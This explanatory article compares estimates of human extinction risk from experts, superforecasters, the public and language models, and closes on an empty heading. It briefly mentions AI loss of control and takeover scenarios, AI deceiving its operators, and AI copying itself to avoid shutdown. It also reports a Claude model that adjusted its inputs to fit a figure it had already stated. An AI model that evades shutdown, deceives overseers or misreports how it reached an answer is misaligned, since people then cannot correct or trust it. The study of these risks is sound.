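# Language model estimates of the probability of human extinction and other catastrophes that cannot be scored

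## What does it mean to put a probability on human extinction?

A probability of human extinction is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely someone thinks it is that humanity will die out, usually from a named cause and before a named date. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published such numbers for asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). More recently, people have begun asking large language models the same questions. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they have learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent one question about AI to several hundred model versions and settings, five times each, and got a usable figure from 97% of the calls.

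A probability of human extinction is a subjective probability, a measure of how confident someone is, given what they know, that extinction will happen. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Other probabilities have a firmer basis, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a four, which rests on the symmetry of the die, or an insurer's figure for a car crash, which rests on records of past crashes.

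The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, regard subjective probabilities about AI extinction as guesses, because the forecaster can point neither to past cases nor to a tested theory. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, including a die's, comes from a prediction method: someone picks a few features of a situation, ignores the rest, and turns those features into a number. Even roulette odds depend on what the method leaves out. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted the wheel better than the official odds did. On this account, the probabilities of a die roll and of extinction differ in how well the method behind each has been shown to work. A machine that measures air pressure and returns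 "60% rain" has also issued a probability, whether or not it believes anything. Kauk is right to caution that model outputs are not beliefs, but that alone does not make them worthless, because their worth depends on the method that produced them.

### Extinction, catastrophe, existential catastrophe

Much confusion comes from people forecasting different events under similar names. The fullest set of human forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 1918 influenza would not have counted as a catastrophe,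 since it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The superforecasters' median forecast was a 4% chance of catastrophe from nuclear war by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of extinction, so confusing the two terms leads to an error of about a factor of fifty.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also outcomes that leave people alive and permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a catastrophe existential only if humanity cannot recover from it, however many people it kills. Permanence is hard to forecast, though. Greaves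 points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last.

Kauk's question to the models belongs in this wider class. It covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and has no end date. An answer to it is not directly comparable to an XPT extinction forecast, which covers a narrower event and ends at a fixed year.

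### What a rain forecast has

Some questions have answers that anyone can check, such as whether at least one millimetre of rain will fall at the local weather station tomorrow. The day after that, someone reads the gauge and settles the question as yes or no. Forecasters call this step resolution, and it works because the question specified the place and the amount in advance.

Suppose rain fell on 30 of the last 100 April days at a weather station. The base rate, or how often events of this kind have happened, is 30%. The reference class, or the set of past cases used to calculate that rate, is April days at that station. Another forecaster might count only April days that followed a fall in air pressure and get 55%. Neither class is the true one, a difficulty philosophers have long called the reference class problem. It does little harm in forecasting rain, because forecasters can test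 their choice of class against hundreds of further days.

That test is called calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 60 of every 100 days given a 60% chance of rain. A single dry day after a 60% forecast is almost no evidence either way. A good forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the days that turn out wet than to the days that stay dry. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

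Scoring formulas reward both qualities. Write p for the forecast and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. For a 10% forecast of an event that does not happen:

- Brier score: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
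- Logarithmic score: ln(1 − 0.10) = ln 0.90 ≈ −0.105

Had the event happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.81 and about −2.303. Both formulas are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really think. For example, if it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% averages a Brier score of 0.09. Always saying 0% or always saying 20% would average 0.10, a worse score.

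### What extinction lacks

Human extinction has no past cases, so it has no base rate in the ordinary sense. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that any route to extinction would take events that have been very rare in history or have never occurred. The closest thing to a record is how long humans have survived. From the long history of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. That limit covers risks such as volcanoes and asteroids. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, because almost all of the record predates them. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a warning from the researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways early humans were not.

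People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the central unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who has defended treating even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. But there have been thousands of failed negotiations, and it is hard to name even one event comparable to the end of humanity.

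Extinction is also an unresolvable question, meaning that its outcome can't be used for scoring because it comes too late or leaves no one to do the scoring. For example, a user named lbiii (2024) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether AI will have reduced humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 July 2100, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be left to enter it.

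### The asteroid exception

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, even though nobody has witnessed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) generated five million simulated objects from a model of the real population, followed each orbit for 150 years, and found three that hit the Earth. That is 4 hits per billion objects per year. Surveys suggest that about 22,800 real objects measure 140 metres or more, which multiplies out to roughly 9 chances in 100,000 each year, or one impact in about 11,000 years. Because the simulation produced only three hits, one fewer would have lowered the estimate to 6 in 100,000 and one more would have raised it to 12. Still, the other estimates that Nugent and colleagues list, going back to 1941, all lie between 1 and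 50 in 100,000.

Small impacts provide separate evidence about large ones. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, counted 14 objects wider than about 7.5 metres that United States government satellites saw enter the atmosphere in 30 years. The energies of such fireballs follow a power law, in which impacts become rarer by a fixed factor each time the energy grows tenfold. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) confirms this pattern over a roughly thousandfold range of energy, which gives some reason to extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. Scientists estimate the effects of such impacts from physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

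Even this estimate is uncertain. For asteroids of the size Chow and Brown studied, satellite data show an impact every two to three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years, and nobody has yet explained the gap. Nugent and colleagues stress that there is little data against which to check models of worldwide damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid over one kilometre wide will strike in the coming century, but people might well survive such an impact. Astronomers can at least investigate a tenfold disagreement by counting more asteroids. The unknowns with AI are technical progress and human decisions, which Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model.

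### How a language model arrives at its number

A language model asked for the probability of human extinction writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model produces an answer such as "0.10" in the same way as any other text, without simulating the world's future. This written number is the model's stated probability.

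The probabilities that the model computes over next words describe what text is likely to follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 60% chance of writing 0.10, a 25% chance of writing 0.05 and a 15% chance of writing 0.15. The 60% is the chance of getting that particular answer, not a measure of how likely extinction is. Asking once produces one of the three numbers, and the average over many attempts settles near 0.095. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that the usual procedure keeps the digit drawn and discards the probabilities of the other possible digits.

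The random draw is why repeated runs of the same prompt can differ. When a model writes out its reasoning first, an early difference in wording can affect the final figure. Kauk used the providers' default settings, which leave the random draw on, and found that a single run had a reliability of 0.54, meaning that only about half of the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings. The rest was chance. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85. A single screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence even of what that chatbot usually says.

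Researchers can also use next-word probabilities directly to measure a model's confidence in its answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods. In one, researchers prompt the model to write the probability that its answer is correct. In the other, the model judges the answer true or false, and researchers divide the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If those are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75, even if the model would have written a different number when asked for one.

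A model's stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), those probabilities explained only 4.9% to 8.4% of the variation in stated confidence, depending on the measure. It is still unclear which of the two is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions and finds that the result can change with the method of comparison. Kauk's figures for extinction are stated probabilities, like those human forecasters give. They depend on elicitation, the whole procedure for getting a number out of a person or a model. Kauk's prompt, for instance, also required a 90% interval, a choice among four causes and a short explanation.

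### Level, ranking and change

People want different things from these probabilities, some harder to provide than others. The most ambitious is an absolute level, which matters when a decision depends on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. In Höltgen's umbrella example, if getting soaked is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. A government weighing the cost of a precaution against the chance of disaster also has a threshold, and a 10% chance could justify a precaution that a 0.01% chance would not.

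Someone with a fixed budget may need only a ranking of risks, which could be right even if every probability is wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over about a century at 10% from AI, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural causes. The XPT superforecasters gave 0.38%, 0.074% and 0.0043% for extinction from these causes by 2100. The order is the same, although the probabilities are far apart and the events differ somewhat. Hadshar says that the ratios agree too, but Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. Rankings also depend on how the outcome is defined. For catastrophe instead of extinction, the same superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, at 4%, compared with 2.13% for AI.

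The least demanding use of these estimates is to track change over time. Kauk proposes repeating the measurement as new models appear to see whether the risk they state changes. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high can still show a rising fever, provided the same thermometer is used each time. With language models, the wording of the question can stay fixed, but the model is replaced every few months, so a change in the estimate may not reflect a change in the risk.

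## What probabilities have experts, superforecasters and the public given?

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, also writing with the institute, mistakenly swaps the two numbers, since Hadshar's own tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI and 15 in existential risk generally, and most of the others worked on nuclear weapons or biological threats.

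Participants first wrote down their forecasts and reasons alone. The organisers then grouped them into teams to compare and debate their answers. Each team wrote a shared document with the strongest case for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the points on which members still disagreed. Good explanations could win prizes. For dates after 2030, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, since nobody could yet check the forecasts against outcomes. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

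Hadshar reports these median forecasts from the superforecasters:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from each named cause add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave when asked directly about extinction from any cause. Medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total, and the 1% also covers causes that the organisers didn't name.

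The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' medians as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction from any cause. The AI specialists put catastrophe from AI at 12%, roughly six times the superforecasters' figure, and extinction from AI at 3%, roughly eight times. Experts also put nuclear extinction at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

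The groups' medians differ by a much larger factor for earlier dates. For extinction by AI before 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI specialists' was 0.02%, 200 times as high. For 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of 37.

Forecasters also disagreed widely within each group. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. With so much disagreement among so few people, even the medians are imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists'. These intervals show how much a median might have changed if the organisers had recruited different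 people of the same kind, but they don't measure how unsure each forecaster felt.

### What AI researchers answered

Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of their own in October 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. They contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the mean was 9%.

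Respondents also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk later asked language models about the same outcome.

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
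| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Taken together, these answers are inconsistent. If people lose control of an AI system and it destroys them, then AI advances have destroyed them, so the first outcome cannot be more likely than the second. Yet the median probability given for the first was twice as high, as in a smaller 2022 survey. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

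Restricting the question to the next 100 years had little effect. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century or many of them paid little attention to the date.

For the first wording, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately report either figure.

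The survey by Grace and colleagues had a 15% response rate, so people who already worried about AI may have been overrepresented. To limit this bias, the researchers paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. They found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, though they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried.

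The researchers' forecasts of AI progress varied greatly with the wording of the question. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such large effects of wording are a reason not to take any one answer at face value.

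### Forecasts since the tournament

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with people who strongly disagreed about AI. For eight weeks, 11 "concerned" participants and 11 sceptics read, argued and looked for the source of their disagreement. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

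At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the medians do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

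Superforecasters' estimates stayed low in 2025. In a survey for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, their median probability that AI would destroy humanity by 2100 was 0.15%. However, they were asked only for an intuitive impression, so their estimates took far less work than the XPT forecasts.

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, its organisers asked attendees, who were leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. A high median is unsurprising in this group, because people who consider the danger negligible seldom choose careers in preventing it.

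The attendees also understood the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore can't be used as a forecast of extinction. It isn't strictly a forecast about AI either, because the question didn't specify a cause.

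*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from the newest large panel, which cover catastrophe instead of extinction. AI experts gave estimates under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, as defined in the XPT, by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%. In that second case, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

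Even the 10% is a little below the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The 2% is close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. The two panels contain different people, so the comparison shows how much an "expert estimate" can depend on which experts the organisers invite, not that anyone has become less worried.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

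Superforecasters may have given lower probabilities than experts because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive in time to do much harm. If so, the gap should close when both groups assume that it will arrive. Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament that tested this. Respondents' original median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ratio of about nine. When they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, a ratio of six. When they assumed instead that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%. Doubts about the arrival of powerful AI explain part of the disagreement, but the experts' median was still at least three times the superforecasters' under either assumption.

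Rosenberg and colleagues found the same with their smaller groups. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected 2045 to be the year AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected 2450.

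Superforecasters and experts have since moved closer on AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The median superforecaster expected most of the panel to agree by 2047 that AI can outperform highly skilled professionals at non-physical work, and the median expert expected this by 2050.

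Superforecasters do think AI will probably cause serious harm. In the institute's later survey of major risks, they gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' median was 62%. If the two groups still disagree about extinction, they probably disagree about how likely serious harm is to escalate to the death of almost everyone.

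The XPT teams debated that step at length. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

The choice of experts probably contributed as well. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the institute's full report, which a reader quotes in a comment on the announcement of the XPT results. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

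The forecasts give this explanation some support. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, as expected if some people were more pessimistic about everything. The nuclear and biological specialists put AI extinction at 2%, five times the superforecasters' figure, although AI was not their field. But recruitment is unlikely to be the full explanation. Grace and colleagues drew their sample from publication records and still found a median of 5%, though for a broader outcome with no fixed date.

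Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement between the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The researchers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates.

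Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. However, even without this bias, someone who sincerely expects little to happen until AI becomes far more capable would give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

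Forecasting skill does not establish that the lower estimates are right either. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A commenter on the tournament's announcement also points out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, both with strong recent records, give higher figures for AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster.

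The remaining disagreement is largely about where to start. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. This is the reference class problem again, and further argument had little effect on the disagreement. The two sides came closest when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

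### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The public's answers depend even more on how the question is asked. The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These medians fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different format. They showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Then they asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

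The new median for extinction was 750,000 times lower than the old median of 5%, and the new median for AI was 600,000 times lower than the old one. Changes in the world or in what respondents knew could not account for differences this large.

The follow-up used a different answer format and also gave examples, and either change might have lowered the answers. People mostly meet percentages in everyday matters such as elections and rain, where 1% already seems tiny, and they meet "1 in a million" in talk of lotteries. Several of the examples were extremely rare events, which encouraged people to think in millions. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group everyday examples as "1 in X". Until someone does this, the size of each effect is unknown.

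The lower answer is not a reliable measure of the public's real view. The public's figure of 1 in 15 million for extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and AI, is about 650 times lower than the XPT superforecasters' estimate for asteroids, volcanoes and similar natural causes alone, which was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. Most respondents in both surveys probably had no stable number in mind. They may have wanted to say "possible but very unlikely" and picked a figure that sounded right in the format they were given.

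Other answers from the public support this. Williams reports that the median graduate expected humanity to die out in 2500 but only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born before 2100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, far above the graduates' 2%.

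The follow-up did not include experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If a change of format lowered the AI specialists' answer by a factor of only ten, from 3% to 0.3%, it would be slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Grace and colleagues accept that their own respondents might be susceptible too.

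There is therefore no single human baseline for a language model's answer. A fair comparison needs a human figure for the same outcome, the same period and, ideally, the same answer format. For Kauk's question, the closest match is the first of Grace and colleagues' three wordings, which also sets no end date. Even then, the result depends on which average is used. An answer of 10% is twice the AI researchers' median of 5% but below their mean of 16.2%.

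## What probabilities do language models give, and how do they compare?

In March 2024, well before Kauk's study, a user of an online forum reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had given a 30–50% probability that a future superintelligent AI would harm humanity if people did not radically change their priorities. Harm to humanity covers far more than extinction. When the user started a new session with part of the same conversation, Claude gave no number.

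Another user repeatedly got 30–40% from a stronger Claude model and asked it for a calculation. The model multiplied 80%, 60% and 70% to get 33.6%. When the user questioned these inputs, the model changed the 80% to 95% and the 70% to 60%, which gave 34.2%. The answer hardly changed, which suggests that the model fitted the calculation to a number it had already written.

### How Kauk asked

Anecdotes like these are hard to compare because each conversation was worded differently. Kauk sent the same text to every model. Its main question is taken word for word from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The question covers both extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI, and it has no deadline.

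Kauk took the models from OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to models from many developers. He left out models built for narrower jobs, such as coding or role-play, and models that answer by searching the web. After he dropped a few more for invalid answers or missing data, 241 models from 33 developers remained. On 6 November 2026 he queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, which controls how much the model writes out for itself before it answers. The models had no web access and no system prompt, the background instructions that usually tell a chatbot how to behave. The 3,330 calls cost about $35 in total.

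The models' prompt included text that the AI researchers did not get in the human survey. It described the four causes that models had to choose from and mentioned bioterrorism, autonomous weapons and AI systems that deceive their operators. Such vivid examples might raise a model's answer, but Kauk did not test a version without them. The required format also put the probability before the explanation, so a model with reasoning switched off wrote its number before any argument for it.

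### Ten percent, with little variation

At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When Grace and colleagues put this question to 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' mean and median are close because no minority of models raised the mean with very high estimates, as some researchers did. "About 10%" is therefore a fair description of most models, but the researchers' answers varied too widely for any single number to describe most of them.

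The models named loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of their answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and deliberate misuse in almost none. Loss of control dominated partly because each answer had to name a single cause. A race between companies could lead one of them to release a system that nobody can control, but a model that gave this scenario the highest probability still had to choose between competitive pressure and loss of control. The choice also varied between runs, and all runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

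More expensive models gave higher probabilities. Kauk estimates that a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens would give 7.0%, and one costing $16 would give 13.2%. He uses price as a rough proxy for capability, so more capable models may give higher probabilities. The release dates are evidence against this, because models have become much more capable over the years at any given price, yet newer models did not give clearly higher probabilities. The odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rose by 6% per year of release, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% fall to a 22% rise, so there could still be a modest upward trend.

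Newer models gave more similar best guesses. The standard deviation of the guesses was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since. But the newer models' 90% intervals reached higher, indicating more uncertainty.

Chinese models gave odds 25% higher than American models did, which would turn a 10% estimate into about 12%. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant.

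Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the interval. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower with reasoning off and 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning. If models reached their estimates by working through the arguments, longer reasoning would probably move individual models' estimates up or down. Kauk reports only the average effect, so large rises in some models could have cancelled out large falls in others.

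### Why the two spreads are different things

The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points, five times the models' 4.6. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that models agree on a question that divides humans.

The models' values vary less than the researchers' answers partly because each model's value is an average of five runs, which removes much of the random variation, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability of 0.54 for a single run allows a rough correction, since it implies that chance accounts for 0.46 of the variance. Averaging five runs cuts that part to a fifth, or about 0.09, so the total variance falls from 1 to about 0.63. Correcting for this raises the models' standard deviation from 4.6 to about 5.8 points. The researchers' answers would still vary four times as much, so averaging explains only a small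 part of the gap.

The more important difference is that the models are not independent. There are about seven per developer, and models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. The researchers have also read some of the same arguments, but they have different training and experience, and many of them disagree. The range from 3.5% to 15.8% describes how much current models differ from each other and is not a margin of error for the risk itself.

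Language models also give narrow ranges of estimates for more ordinary dangers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 study of how much AI helps attackers, used language models to simulate a panel of experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but were less spread out. They also rose less steadily than the human estimates as the hypothetical AI became able to do harder tasks, although a more capable tool should make an attacker at least as dangerous.

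### Which human figures match

Kauk's 10% can look high or low depending on the human estimate it is compared with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 survey at Harvard University, put an adapted version of the same question to people attending an event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The survey's write-up gives several possible reasons for the large gap from the AI researchers, including who chose to attend, an added remark in the question, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and two years of AI progress. The mean estimate from Metaculus users was much lower, at 5% for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to March 2026 figures in an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

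| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer | Comparable with the models' 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | Median 10.0%, mean 10.2% | |
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Same | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Yes |
| 655 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Same | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Roughly; it has a deadline |
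| Harvard event audience (*Views on AI Existential Risk*) | Nearly the same | None | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% | Roughly; answers in bands, self-selected audience |
| Concerned participants and sceptics (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% | Roughly; it has a deadline, and the groups were chosen to disagree |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Median 0.38% | No; narrower outcome |
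| XPT AI specialists | Same | 2100 | Median 3% | No; narrower outcome |
| AI experts in 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Catastrophe caused by AI (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No; different outcome |
| Metaculus users (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction, any cause | 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI | No; narrower outcome |

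The models' figure is 26 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two figures answer different questions, so the ratio is a poor guide to how far the estimates would differ on the same question. One person could consistently give both estimates if they thought AI would probably not kill everyone this century but might well end up in permanent control.

Some of the matches in the table are coincidences. AI experts who assumed rapid progress gave 10%, the same as the models' median, but they were estimating the probability of mass death by 2100, and most people would survive in many such cases.

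Estimates are also hard to compare when they have no deadline. Under slow AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If a model's answer has no date, we can't infer what probability it would have given for 2100. The simplest fix would be to give models the XPT questions, with their definitions and dates, but no systematic study has done this.

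### Nuclear war, pandemics and all causes together

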